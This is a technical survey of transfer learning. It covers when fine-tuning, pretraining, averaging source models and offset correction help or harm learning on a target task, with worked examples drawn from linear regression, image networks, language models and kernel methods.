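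Wu, Zou and colleagues prove a version of this in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, for learners that see each example once and gradually reduce the step size. Fine-tuning on n examples barely changes the starting error in directions where the mean square of the inputs is below about log n/(γn), where γ is the initial step size. They assume that both tasks have the same best coefficients, so the source model is wrong only because its data were limited. More source data can then replace target data, and for a large class of problems about n² source examples do as well as n target examples. Under concept shift, source data cannot replace target data in this way, because more source data only bring the learner closer to the wrong coefficients.

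### When the leftover error does harm

*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* gives conditions under which fine-tuning a source model to fit the target data exactly beats reaching an exact fit from zero coefficients. The source model is a minimum-norm fit to noisy data. The fine-tuned coefficients equal the minimum-norm fit to the target data alone plus the source model's component in the directions those data do not cover.

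For inputs spread equally in all directions, fine-tuning has the lower expected error under the same condition that Hedges derived for vanishing penalties. In Hedges's notation, with p coefficients and n_S source examples, it can be written as

‖θ_T‖² − ‖θ_S − θ_T‖² > σ_S² p/(p − n_S − 1).

The right side measures the harm from noise in the source model. It grows with n_S, so extra source data can turn a helpful source into a harmful one. Suppose there are 300 coefficients, 50 target examples and a noise variance of 1 in both tasks, with ‖θ_T‖² = 10 and ‖θ_S − θ_T‖² = 4. The paper's formulas give a target-only excess risk of 8.53 and the following values after fine-tuning.

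| Source examples | Excess risk after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.87 |
| 177 | 6.79 |
| 250 | 8.62 |
| 290 | 30.55 |

The best number of source examples is about 177. Fine-tuning neither helps nor hurts at 249 and starts to do harm at 250. The steep rise in error near 300 is the peak that Dar and colleagues found in source models with about as many examples as coefficients, and the target data cannot correct most of it. The harm comes from how the source model was fitted, since the two tasks are the same in every row. With many more than 300 source examples, ordinary least squares averages out the noise and the problem disappears.

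A difference between the source and target inputs can be similarly harmful. In one simulation with 25 target and 75 source examples, fine-tuning did worse than target-only learning when the source inputs varied in different directions from the target inputs. Scaling up the source inputs, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise, brought fine-tuning roughly level with target-only learning.

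### Several pretrained models

If one source model is too noisy, a learner might average several. Boharon and Dar study a learner that is penalized for its distance from each of m pretrained models, which amounts to pulling it towards their average. As with a single source, the models still influence the learner under a tiny penalty when there are more coefficients than target examples. They prove that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the learner approaches the target-only minimum-norm fit plus the part of the source average that the target examples don't cover. Fine-tuning from that average ends at the same solution.

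Their baseline is optimally tuned ridge regression. Let S be the expected squared size of the target coefficients, δ² the expected squared difference between a source task and the target task, and ρ the smaller of n_S/d and 1. If the sources are equally good and the learner tunes its penalty perfectly, transfer beats ridge regression when

δ² + σ_S² d/(|d − n_S| − 1) < S(m + (m − 1)(1 − ρ)).

For a single overparameterised model, this condition reduces to the earlier one, with averages in place of fixed values. Each additional model raises the right side, so enough models can turn negative transfer into a gain, provided their errors are independent. If they all trained on the same unsuitable task, averaging would preserve their shared errors.

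Overparameterised source models share one error even when their tasks differ only at random. A minimum-norm fit shrinks their coefficients by a factor of n_S/d on average, and averaging more models does not remove this shrinkage. Boharon and Dar prove that the target error therefore stays above its minimum even with infinitely many models. They undo the shrinkage by multiplying the source coefficients by d/n_S.

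This remedy also multiplies the noise. With d = 100, n_S = 50, S = 1 and δ² = σ_S² = 0.1, their formulas give the following squared errors for the source average, compared with 1 for an estimate of zero.

| Pretrained models | Plain average | Average after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 | 1.608 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.322 |
| 20 | 0.270 | 0.080 |

Doubling a single model makes it worse than zero, because the shrinkage limited its noise. The correction starts to help at five models. More generally, it helps only with more than 1 + d/n_S models, however small the noise is. A learner that does not know n_S can choose the multiplier using validation data, but in the experiments this choice sometimes shrank the source further when there were few models.

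These results all assume linear models, and most assume inputs spread equally in all directions. A deep network changes its features as it trains, so the directions in which training leaves the weights unchanged are no longer fixed. Whether the network's starting point still matters has to be tested by experiment.

### Image networks trained from scratch

The most direct test trains the same network twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) did this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* for object detection, where a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. The pretrained weights came from classifying ImageNet photographs, and the target data were COCO's roughly 118,000 labelled training images. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

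The benefit of pretraining depended on how long the networks trained. After 180,000 steps, a 50-layer network scored 40.3 with pretraining and 36.8 without it. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. An experimenter who stopped at the usual time for fine-tuning would have credited pretraining with a 3.5-point gain that disappears with longer training. Xu and colleagues found the same problem of an undertrained baseline with DNA models.

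Kaiming He and colleagues then reduced the number of target images. They tuned the training settings for the pretrained network and reused them for the randomly initialised one, which favours pretraining.

| Training images | With pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 images, a separate search for good settings raised the score for training from scratch to 5.4, still far below the 9.9 reached with pretraining. The linear theory predicts this pattern for a good source, since the starting point matters most when the data constrain the solution least. Shabanzadeh and colleagues saw the same convergence as they trained GPT-2 on more code. But the number of images is only a rough guide to where the convergence happens. On PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with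 about 15,000 training images but fewer objects in each, pretraining still scored 82.7, compared with 77.6 from scratch.

Pretraining may have done some harm on one measure. When He and colleagues counted a box as correct only if it closely overlapped the object, training from scratch scored 1.0 point higher for the 50-layer network and 0.8 higher for a 101-layer one. Pretraining could plausibly make location less precise, because ImageNet classification trains a network to name objects but not to locate them. The differences are small, though, and the study mainly shows that the benefit of pretraining can vanish.

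ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects are less like medical scans than like COCO's images. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared ImageNet pretraining with random initialization on retinal photographs and chest X-rays in *Transfusion*. They used two standard large networks and four smaller ones of their own design, and trained each version three times. They scored each network by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a diseased image above a healthy one.

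On the retinal photographs, with around 200,000 images, pretraining raised the 50-layer network from 96.4 to 96.7 per cent and changed the smaller networks by at most 0.1 points. On the chest X-rays, pretraining helped all five networks tested for oedema, by 0.6 to 4.9 points. For consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, it hurt four of the five by 1.0 to 2.0 points, although the pretrained weights and the X-rays were the same for both conditions. The individual losses are uncertain, because each network had only three runs, with a spread between runs of up to 1.5 points. But they are better evidence of negative transfer than most reports of it, because each loss is measured against the same network trained from scratch.

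Raghu and colleagues also cut the retinal data to 5,000 images. The 50-layer network then scored 94.6 with pretraining and 92.2 without, a gain of 2.4 points. But two of their smaller networks scored 93.6 from scratch, so the gain over the best network in the comparison trained without pretraining is only 1.0 point.

They also measured how far training moved the networks from their starting weights. The lowest layer changed much less in the large network than in a small one, whether the starting weights were random or pretrained. The large network's final filters still resembled its initial ones, while the small network erased some of the edge detectors it had inherited. This fits the linear account, in which a model with more parameters than it needs can fit the target data without moving far. It also shows that inherited filters can persist without doing harm. The large network kept most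 of its photographic filters and still did slightly better on retinal images than when trained from scratch, presumably because filters for edges and textures are useful for both kinds of picture.

Some of the benefit of pretrained weights does not depend on the features the source network learned. When Raghu and colleagues initialized networks with random weights at the same scale as the pretrained ones, the networks still trained much faster than from an ordinary random start. Faster training is therefore weak evidence that the source features suit the target task.

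### Frozen features and distorted features

A learner can also use linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only the last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared this with fine-tuning the whole network. Each method was tested on new images similar to the fine-tuning data and on images from a shifted distribution, such as satellite pictures of Africa and Europe after training on pictures of North America.

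On familiar kinds of image, fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 85.1 per cent, compared with 82.9 for probing. Over ten shifted test sets, fine-tuning averaged 59.3 per cent and probing 66.2. Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network, in which fine-tuning changes the features only along directions in the training data. The last layer applies to every input, so as it adapts to the changed features, it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

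The effect appears in a network with one feature that predicts v(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂) when the truth is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Every training input is (1, 0), so the data give no information about the coefficient of x₂. The pretrained feature is B = (1, 1), which is right up to scale, and the last layer starts at v = 0. Probing keeps B and learns v = 2, which is correct everywhere. Fine-tuning changes v and B₁ together, and with very small steps v² − B₁² stays constant. Training ends when vB₁ = 2, at v = 1.25 and B₁ = 1.60. Because B₂ is still 1, the prediction at (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

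Kumar and colleagues assume good features, but the same calculation works for bad ones. Suppose the pretrained feature is (1, −1), which has the wrong sign for x₂. The predictions at (0, 1), where the true value is 2, are as follows.

| Pretrained feature | Probing | Fine-tuning | Tiny random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: (1, 1) | 2.00 | 1.25 | about 0 |
| Wrong: (1, −1) | −2.00 | −1.25 | about 0 |

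Fine-tuning distorts part of a good feature, and for the same reason it retains less of a bad one, though it still does worse than training from scratch when the feature is wrong. The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. In some of Kumar and colleagues' tests with features from an older, weaker pretraining method, probing lost its advantage over fine-tuning on shifted images.

The full mechanism is probably messier in deep networks. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the features of the shifted images moved nearly as far. The remedy that the theory suggests is to probe first, so that the last layer already suits the features, and then fine-tune. This worked well, giving 85.7 per cent accuracy on familiar images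 and 68.9 per cent on shifted ones.

These results compare two uses of the same pretrained network. Kumar and colleagues mention that both beat training from scratch, so the 59.3 per cent reflects a poor use of a good source, not negative transfer. Many newer studies also compare only ways of using a pretrained network. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, search automatically for which layers to freeze and how fast to train the others. They report higher accuracy than other fine-tuning methods on nine image datasets, some of them medical. A hospital could use such a result to choose a fine-tuning method, but not to decide whether to start from the pretrained network at all.

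### Longer pretraining and larger steps

A better language model can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on examples of how to respond to users' requests. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it was trained on more text, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word pieces) did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions.

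The saved versions came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Eventually this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement from more pretraining.

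Springer and colleagues measured the harm against an earlier version of the same model. They did not train a model on the instruction data alone, and such a model would almost certainly have been far worse. They also did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. Their result is closer to Hedges's finding that the source model that performs best on its own task need not be the best one for transfer.

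It also involves the opposite problem from the linear examples, since fine-tuning keeps too little of a good source. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that how much it keeps depends partly on the learning rate. They fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters and compared the resulting models at the same training loss on the new data. Those trained at higher learning rates had moved further from the pretrained model's internal representations and scored lower on six tests of general ability. This too compares fine-tuned models with one another, using the pretrained model as the reference.

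Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a regression model with 100 coefficients, each the product of two trainable numbers. The target depended on features 0 to 45, while the pretrained model used features 23 to 66. The data had no noise and fewer examples than coefficients, and they trained every version until it fitted the data almost perfectly. Smaller training steps left more of the pretrained weight on features 46 to 66, which the target did not use. Training from very small random weights recovered the target's features.

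Rofin and colleagues treat the loss of pretrained features as forgetting, which is the right description if those features will be needed again. For the target task alone, however, any weight left on features 46 to 66 is error. Larger steps therefore help against a bad source in this model because they remove pretrained features, which is also why they damage a good source. They don't help in a plain linear model, where any step size that converges leads to the solution nearest the source.

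## When does learning only the difference from the source model help?

Offset transfer leaves the source model unchanged and uses the target data only to learn a correction to it. This works well when the correction is easier to learn than the target function. It does harm when the source model contains complications that the target function lacks, because the correction then has to remove them.

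### The offset algorithm

Given a source model f_S and n target examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the learner takes four steps.

1. It computes the source model's prediction f_S(xᵢ) at every target input.
2. It subtracts these predictions from the outputs, which leaves the residuals rᵢ = yᵢ − f_S(xᵢ).
3. It fits a correction ĝ to the pairs (xᵢ, rᵢ).
4. It predicts f_S(x) + ĝ(x) for a new input x.

Du, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions*, give an example where the difference is easier to learn than the target function. The source function oscillates faster and faster as x approaches 0, and the target is the same function plus x. Learning the target directly takes enough examples to trace every oscillation. If the source model is exact, subtracting its predictions leaves x plus noise. A straight line fitted to n of these residuals has an excess risk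 of about 2σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 1 and 100 examples, the excess risk is about 0.02.

Kuzborskij and Orabona showed that biased regularisation of linear models also amounts to fitting a correction. The correction can instead come from a flexible class of functions. In *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, Lin and Reimherr (2024) describe a version that fits both the source model and the correction by kernel ridge regression, which penalises rougher functions more.

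Learning only the offset from the source model can take fewer examples when the offset is smoother than the target function. For a target function of one input with smoothness 1 and an offset with smoothness 3, the minimax error from n examples is of order n^(−2/3) when we learn the target directly and n^(−6/7) when we learn the offset. If we ignore constants and assume the source model fits its own task perfectly, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 1,000 examples without the source and about 215 with it.

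### Other kinds of correction

Subtraction is only one way to use a source prediction. Du and colleagues describe a general scheme with two transformation functions. The first, G, combines the source prediction u with an unknown function w(x) to give the target prediction. The second, H, turns each target output y into a training label whose average is w(x).

| Correction | G(u, w) | H(u, y) |
|---|---|---|
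| Offset | u + w | y − u |
| Scale | u × w | y/u |
| None (target-only learning) | w | y |

The right choice between learning an offset and learning a scale factor is the one that leaves the simplest function w to learn. If the target function is three times a rough source function, the offset is twice the source function and just as rough, whereas the scale factor is the constant 3. But scaling can amplify noise, since dividing by a source prediction of 0.1 makes the noise ten times as large. The theory of Du and colleagues therefore covers scaling only when the source function is bounded away from zero.

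Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Affine Model Transformation*, ask which transformations lead to the best predictor whatever the target distribution is. Most curved ones fail because they do not preserve averages. Suppose the output at some input is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so the best prediction is 5. A learner that fits the square roots of the outputs learns their average, 2, and squares it to get 4. Assuming that the transformations are differentiable and invertible, Minami and colleagues prove that the predictor must have the form

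a(f_S(x)) + b(f_S(x)) × c(x).

This affine class contains all three corrections in the table. In offset transfer, a is the source prediction and b is 1, while in target-only learning, a = 0 and b = 1. Minami and colleagues call the class optimal, but the theorem only establishes that such a method aims at the right function. It doesn't cover how well the method learns that function from few examples.

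One experiment tested several corrections on a robot arm with seven joints. The target was the torque at one joint, and the source was a network that predicted the torques at the other six. With 50 target examples, the root-mean-square errors were as follows.

| Target joint | Target-only | Offset in two steps | Sum fitted jointly | Full affine form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the base | 10.8 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
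| Nearest the tip | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The torque at the base has little relation to the other torques, and offset transfer roughly doubled the mean squared error of target-only learning there. The cause is probably the two-step fitting rather than the additive form, because the method in the third column also fits a function of the source features plus a function of the inputs, and it did almost as well as target-only learning. The two-step method first fitted the target outputs from the source features alone, kept that fit, and then learned a correction from the residuals on the same 50 examples. Those residuals are misleading wherever the first fit followed noise. A source model fitted on separate data would not have this problem, so the result is evidence against this two-step procedure more than against offsets in general.

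Du and colleagues compared an offset method with target-only learning on two other robot-arm datasets, using 320 source examples and kernel ridge regression for both methods. With 40 target examples, the offset method had a mean squared error of 0.053, compared with 0.063 for target-only learning. With 320, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.041 and 0.040. With only 10, the offset method did much worse, with an error of 0.146 compared with 0.080, and its results varied widely. The method also multiplied the source prediction by a factor chosen by cross-validation, and ten examples are probably too few to choose that factor reliably.

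In a second experiment, the task was to predict people's response times from brain scans, using 80 examples from the target person and 300 from other people. The source model alone did worse than always predicting the mean, with an average R² of −0.88. The offset method still had an average R² of 0.11, about the same as target-only learning, and its results varied much less between runs.

A correction can also be simple because it involves few features. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) considers a proxy task with plenty of data and a target task with little, where the bias between the two depends on only a few features. A two-step estimator that uses this structure matches the accuracy of averaging the two models or weighting the two datasets, but the target data it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of features instead of the number itself. With 1,000 features,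 the logarithm is about 7. This reduction depends on the bias being concentrated in a few features. Takada and Fujisawa's bound for Transfer Lasso showed how much slower learning can be when the source has many small errors instead.

### One error for the source and one for the offset

How much any such method can achieve depends on both datasets. An early paper, *Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning Under Model Shift* (Wang and Schneider, 2015), bounds the gap between training and target error, and the bound depends on how smoothly the relation changes between the tasks. Like the first bound of Kuzborskij and Orabona, it does not show that the target error itself is low. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (Lin and Reimherr, 2025) bounds the excess risk directly, from below and above.

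They assume concept shift. Write s for the true source function, f* for the true target function and g = f* − s for the offset. Let m_S and m_g be the smoothness of s and g, and let ‖·‖ measure the size of a function together with its derivatives up to that order. There are n_S source examples and n target examples. Lin and Reimherr's lower bound says that no method can have a worst-case excess risk below

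Cη ( R_S² n_S^(−2m_S/(2m_S+d)) + R_g² n^(−2m_g/(2m_g+d)) )

with probability at least 1 − η, where R_S and R_g are the largest sizes allowed for s and g. Their upper bound, for a method that does not need to know the smoothness, is

C′ log²(12/η) ( (‖s‖² + σ_S²)(n_S/log n_S)^(−2m_S/(2m_S+d)) + (‖g‖² + σ_T²)(n/log n)^(−2m_g/(2m_g+d)) ),

also with probability at least 1 − η, where σ_S² and σ_T² stand for the noise in the two tasks. The first term in each bound is the error of learning the source function from source data, and the second is the error of learning the offset from target data. (The theorem also covers other corrections than subtraction, as long as small errors in the parts lead to small errors in the prediction.)

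For example, with one input, m_S = 1, m_g = 3, 100,000 source examples and 100 target examples, the source term is about 0.0005 and the offset term about 0.019, ignoring constants and logarithms. Target-only learning, with a target as rough as the source, has an error of about 0.046. Transfer cuts the error by more than half, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the offset.

The upper bound requires many more source examples than target examples, and the lower bound needs a similar condition, though the theorem does not state one. If the source sample stayed fixed while the target sample grew without limit, the first term of the lower bound would stay above zero, but target-only learning would drive the error to zero, so the bound would be false.

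The two bounds also match only in how they depend on the sample sizes. If the tasks are identical, the offset is zero and the second term of the lower bound vanishes. The upper bound still includes the target noise, because the learner has to estimate the offset without being given that it is zero.

### The shift-to-signal ratio

More source data can reduce only the first term, so their value depends on which term is larger. To compare them, Lin and Reimherr divide the upper bound by ‖s‖² + σ_S². The offset term then has the weight

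ξ = (‖g‖² + σ_T²)/(‖s‖² + σ_S²),

which they call the shift-to-signal ratio. The two terms are equal, up to constants, when ξ reaches

ξ* = (n/log n)^(2m_g/(2m_g+d)) × (n_S/log n_S)^(−2m_S/(2m_S+d)).

Below ξ* the source error dominates and more source data help. Above it, the offset error dominates and they make little difference.

Lin and Reimherr tested this in simulations with one input, 200 target examples and 200 to 1,500 source examples. The source function had smoothness 1, the offset had smoothness 2 or 3, and ξ was 0.25, 1 or 4. For an offset of smoothness 2, the formula gives a ξ* of about 1.6 with 200 source examples and about 0.5 with 1,500. More source data should therefore help throughout at ξ = 0.25, stop helping before 1,500 examples at ξ = 1, and hardly help at ξ = 4. The simulated errors followed this pattern, falling throughout at the lowest ratio and levelling off at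 high ones.

In a second set of simulations, the source sample grew as n^1.5, for n between 40 and 150, so that the offset error would dominate. The error fell at the predicted rate and was well below that of target-only learning in every setting.

The ratio has a geometric reading if we leave out the noise and give all the functions the same smoothness. The source and target functions are then like two arrows from the same point, and the offset is the line between their tips. With θ for the angle between the arrows and r = ‖f*‖/‖s‖ for their relative length, the law of cosines gives

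ξ = 1 + r² − 2r cos θ.

A smaller angle always lowers the ratio. At a fixed angle θ, the ratio is lowest when r = cos θ. Lin and Reimherr say it is lowest when the arrows have the same length, but this is true only when they point in the same direction. At 60 degrees, arrows of equal length give ξ = 1, whereas a target half as long as the source gives 0.75.

Earlier work mostly measured the difference between tasks by the size of the offset alone. In *On Hypothesis Transfer Learning of Functional Linear Models* (2022), where the inputs are whole curves, Lin and Reimherr had already found that the ratio of offset to source signal matters. They now argue that, for the same offset, transfer is more efficient when the source function is larger. This holds for the gain over target-only learning, but not for the error itself. Suppose ‖g‖² = 1, the offset is at right angles to the source function,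 and the sample sizes contribute factors of 0.001 for the source data and 0.01 for the target data. With all constants set to 1, the errors are as follows.

| ‖s‖² | ξ | Transfer error | Target-only error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Transfer error is higher where the ratio is lower, because a larger source function is harder to learn. Transfer looks better there only because the target function is also larger, which raises the error of target-only learning more.

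### Do errors in the source model grow?

The residuals contain more than the offset and the noise. If the source model has an error e(x) = f_S(x) − s(x), each residual is

rᵢ = g(xᵢ) − e(xᵢ) + noise,

so the learner fits the source error along with the offset. Researchers have disagreed about whether this can distort the correction by much more than e itself.

Du and colleagues show that kernel smoothing, which averages the residuals near each input, does not amplify source errors in the correction. The weights in the average add up to 1, so source errors of at most 0.1 can shift the correction by at most 0.1. Their bound for kernel ridge regression is far worse. It multiplies the squared source error by about log n/λ², where λ is the penalty on the correction. The penalty has to shrink as target data accumulate, so for a fixed source sample the bound grows without limit. Du and colleagues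 nevertheless believe that the factor 1/λ² is nearly tight. Lin and Reimherr report that Wang, Oliva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nonparametric Risk and Stability Analysis for Multi-Task Learning Problems* (2016). Both analyses rely on stability, meaning how far a fit can move when its training data change.

Lin and Reimherr object that more target data should not make a good source model harmful. They prove that computing the residuals from an estimated source function adds an error of at most a constant times the source model's error.

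A simple case suggests that they are right. If the correction is a single constant fitted with λ = 0.01, and the source model is too high by e everywhere, then every residual is too low by e, which lowers the correction by e/1.01. This removes nearly all of the source error, leaving the final prediction too high by only about 0.01e. By contrast, the factor 1/λ² would allow the squared error to grow 10,000-fold.

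Something similar holds for every kernel ridge fit at the training inputs. The fit multiplies each component of the residuals by a number between 0 and 1, so the correction removes part of each component of e. New inputs are harder to handle, but Lin and Reimherr's proof covers them for large samples under some conditions on the kernel. The bound of Du and colleagues can still hold, but it is very loose because stability allows for the changes to the data that move the fit the most, and an average squared source error cannot move it that far.

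Neither of these results for kernel ridge regression covers covariate shift.

### A rough source and a smooth target

Lin and Reimherr also compare offset transfer with target-only learning, and conclude that offset transfer's rate is "at least as tight" even when the offset error dominates. Their argument depends on how they choose the smoothness of the target. If the conclusion were true in general, offset transfer could never be slower than target-only learning, apart from constants and the error of the source model.

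The sum of the source function and the offset is provably at least as smooth as the rougher of the two. The comparison then sets the target's smoothness m_T equal to the smaller of their smoothness values, min(m_S, m_g). The offset is then never rougher than the target, and the conclusion follows. However, a sum can be smoother than both of its parts. If the source function has kinks and the target function is smooth, the offset has the same kinks upside down, and they cancel when the learner adds the source back. Taking the minimum therefore treats a smooth target as if it were rough and makes target-only learning look slower than it is.

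Suppose there is one input, the target has smoothness 3 and the source has smoothness 1. The offset is as rough as the source, so m_g = 1. Even with a perfect model of the source function, the error of offset transfer shrinks as n^(−2/3), up to constants, which is slower than the n^(−6/7) rate of target-only learning.

| Target examples n | Offset transfer | Target-only learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.019 |
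| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0027 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00037 |

Offset transfer needs about 7,200 examples to reach the error that target-only learning reaches with 1,000, and the disadvantage grows with the sample size. More source data do not help, because the source model then only reproduces the kinks more accurately. The comparison is fair to offset transfer because the target-only method that Lin and Reimherr analyse reaches its rate, up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing the smoothness in advance.

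These are worst-case rates, so a particular rough source may do less damage. For example, a source function that is smooth apart from one small kink leaves an offset that is easy to learn almost everywhere. But a learner that uses only the residuals cannot determine that the target is smooth, and it cannot guarantee a better rate over all rough sources.

The simulations could not have revealed this problem because in all of them the source had smoothness 1 and the offset had smoothness 2 or 3, which made the target as rough as the source. The 2024 paper by Lin and Reimherr also assigns the source and target functions the same smoothness and requires the offset to be at least as smooth, so its comparison does not account for the advantage of a smoother target either. Du and colleagues state more carefully that transfer improves the rate if the function left to learn is smoother than the target.

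Smoothing the source model before subtracting it might help. This would make it a worse model of the source task but could leave a simpler offset. Similarly, Hedges found that the best source penalty for transfer can be stronger than the best one for the source task.

A smooth target can favour target-only learning in other kinds of transfer too. *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that learns one map from target inputs to source inputs and another from source outputs to target outputs, without adding anything to the source model. If such maps exist and there are at least three inputs, the root-mean-square error is at most of order n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)), where α is the smoothness of the input distributions. The rate for target-only learning is n^(−p/(2p+d)), where p is the smoothness of the target function.

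Cao and colleagues conclude that transfer has the advantage if α + 1 > p. This condition comes from simplifying the exponents for many inputs and is stricter than necessary. For example, α = 1 and p = 4 do not satisfy it, but transfer is still faster with three inputs (its exponent is 0.40, against 0.36 without transfer). With ten inputs, transfer is slower (0.17 against 0.22).

### A source model that never improves

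In the two-term bounds, the source model improves as source data accumulate. A learner who downloads a pretrained model usually cannot improve it, so the first term becomes a constant. If the source model's squared error is 0.01, the bound on total error never falls below about 0.01, however many target examples the learner has. With enough target examples, target-only learning gets below that level.

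The bound can be too pessimistic because a correction can remove part of the source error. With a fixed source model, the learner has to fit f* − f_S, which includes the change of task and any error from poor source training. More target data can reduce only the part of this difference that the correction can express.

Suppose the correction is again a single constant, now without a penalty, and the target noise has variance 1. One source model's predictions are too high by 0.1 everywhere. Another model is right on average, but its error oscillates rapidly with a mean square of 0.01. Before correction, both have an excess risk of 0.01.

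| Target examples n | Constant error | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0201 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

At 100 examples the correction does not help the first model and makes the second one worse, because estimating the constant adds as much error as the source model already had. With more data the constant error disappears, but the ripple remains. A more flexible correction could also remove the ripple, given enough examples to estimate it. If the target function is smooth, that takes more examples than learning the target function from scratch.

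## What if the learner's own model class is wrong too?

The rates for offset transfer assumed that the learner fits the source function and the offset as well as possible. In practice, the learner may use functions that are too rough, too smooth or too simple to match the true ones. This mismatch can do harm even when the source and target tasks are identical.

### Saturation in kernel ridge regression

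Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how alike two inputs are, and the prediction at x is Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), with one weight per training example. The learner chooses the function f of this form that minimises

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel and is larger for rougher functions. Choosing a kernel therefore amounts to assuming a degree of smoothness. The kernel also splits every function into components, from slow oscillations to fast ones, and gives each component an eigenvalue s. Ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of a component and loses the rest. With one input and an assumed smoothness of m′, the eigenvalue of the j-th component is roughly j^(−2m′).

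Ridge regression with a kernel built for rough functions can't take full advantage of a very smooth truth. A penalty of λ shrinks even the slowest-varying component by a share of about λ, so the squared error from shrinkage cannot fall faster than λ². Noise adds about 1/n for every component whose eigenvalue exceeds λ, and there are about λ^(−1/2) such components if the assumed smoothness is 1. The two errors balance when λ is about n^(−2/5), which gives a total error of order n^(−4/5). More smoothness in the truth doesn't improve this rate, a limit called saturation. Lin and Reimherr state that, in general, ridge regression saturates when the truth is more than twice as smooth as the kernel assumes.

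Offset transfer can easily run into this problem. Suppose the source function has smoothness 1 and the offset has smoothness 3, and the learner uses the source's kernel for both. The best possible rate for the offset is n^(−6/7), but ridge regression achieves only n^(−4/5). Ignoring constants, the errors are as follows.

| Target examples n | Ridge, assumed smoothness 1 | Best possible for smoothness 3 |
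|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0027 |
| 10,000 | 0.00063 | 0.00037 |

The loss is modest here. Ridge regression needs about 1,640 examples to reach the error that the best method reaches with 1,000, whereas subtracting a rough source from a smooth target raised that number to about 7,200. Saturation does more harm when the offset is even simpler, such as a straight line. The best rate is then 1/n, and at 1,000 examples the saturated error is about four times the best method's.

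Ridge regression saturates because of the way it shrinks components. Kernel principal component regression leaves every component above a threshold unchanged, and gradient descent removes the error in slow components exponentially fast, so neither saturates. Lin and Reimherr object that switching to such a method restricts the choice of algorithm, but this seems a minor drawback unless the learner has a particular reason to use ridge regression.

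### A kernel that is always too smooth

Assuming too much smoothness is easier to repair. Suppose the kernel is built for smoothness 3 but the true function has smoothness 1. The penalty suited to smoothness 3, λ = n^(−6/7), gives a worst-case error of order n^(−2/7), or about 0.14 at 1,000 examples. Lowering λ to n^(−2) reduces the error to order n^(−2/3), or 0.01, which is the best possible rate for smoothness 1.

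Lin and Reimherr take this to its limit with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²), whose functions are infinitely smooth. They keep the bandwidth h fixed as data accumulate and let the penalty shrink exponentially, as

λ = exp(−C n^(2/(2m+d))),

where C is a constant, m the true smoothness and d the number of inputs. The penalty has to be this small because the error in approximating a function of smoothness m falls only as (log 1/λ)^(−m). The learner can afford it because the kernel's eigenvalues shrink so quickly that few components escape the penalty. Under some conditions, they prove that ridge regression, gradient descent and related methods all reach the best possible rate with this kernel, n^(−2m/(2m+d)).

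The formula for λ contains the unknown m, so the learner tries a grid of values. It fits a model for each value on part of the data and keeps the one with the lowest error on the rest. This replaces n with n/log n in the error bound. At 1,000 examples and smoothness 3, that multiplies the bound by about 5, more than the factor of 1.5 lost to saturation in the table. The bound is probably pessimistic, and a learner with an ordinary kernel also has to choose λ from data. Still, the reason to use the Gaussian kernel is that it works at every smoothness, and the gain in any one problem may be small.

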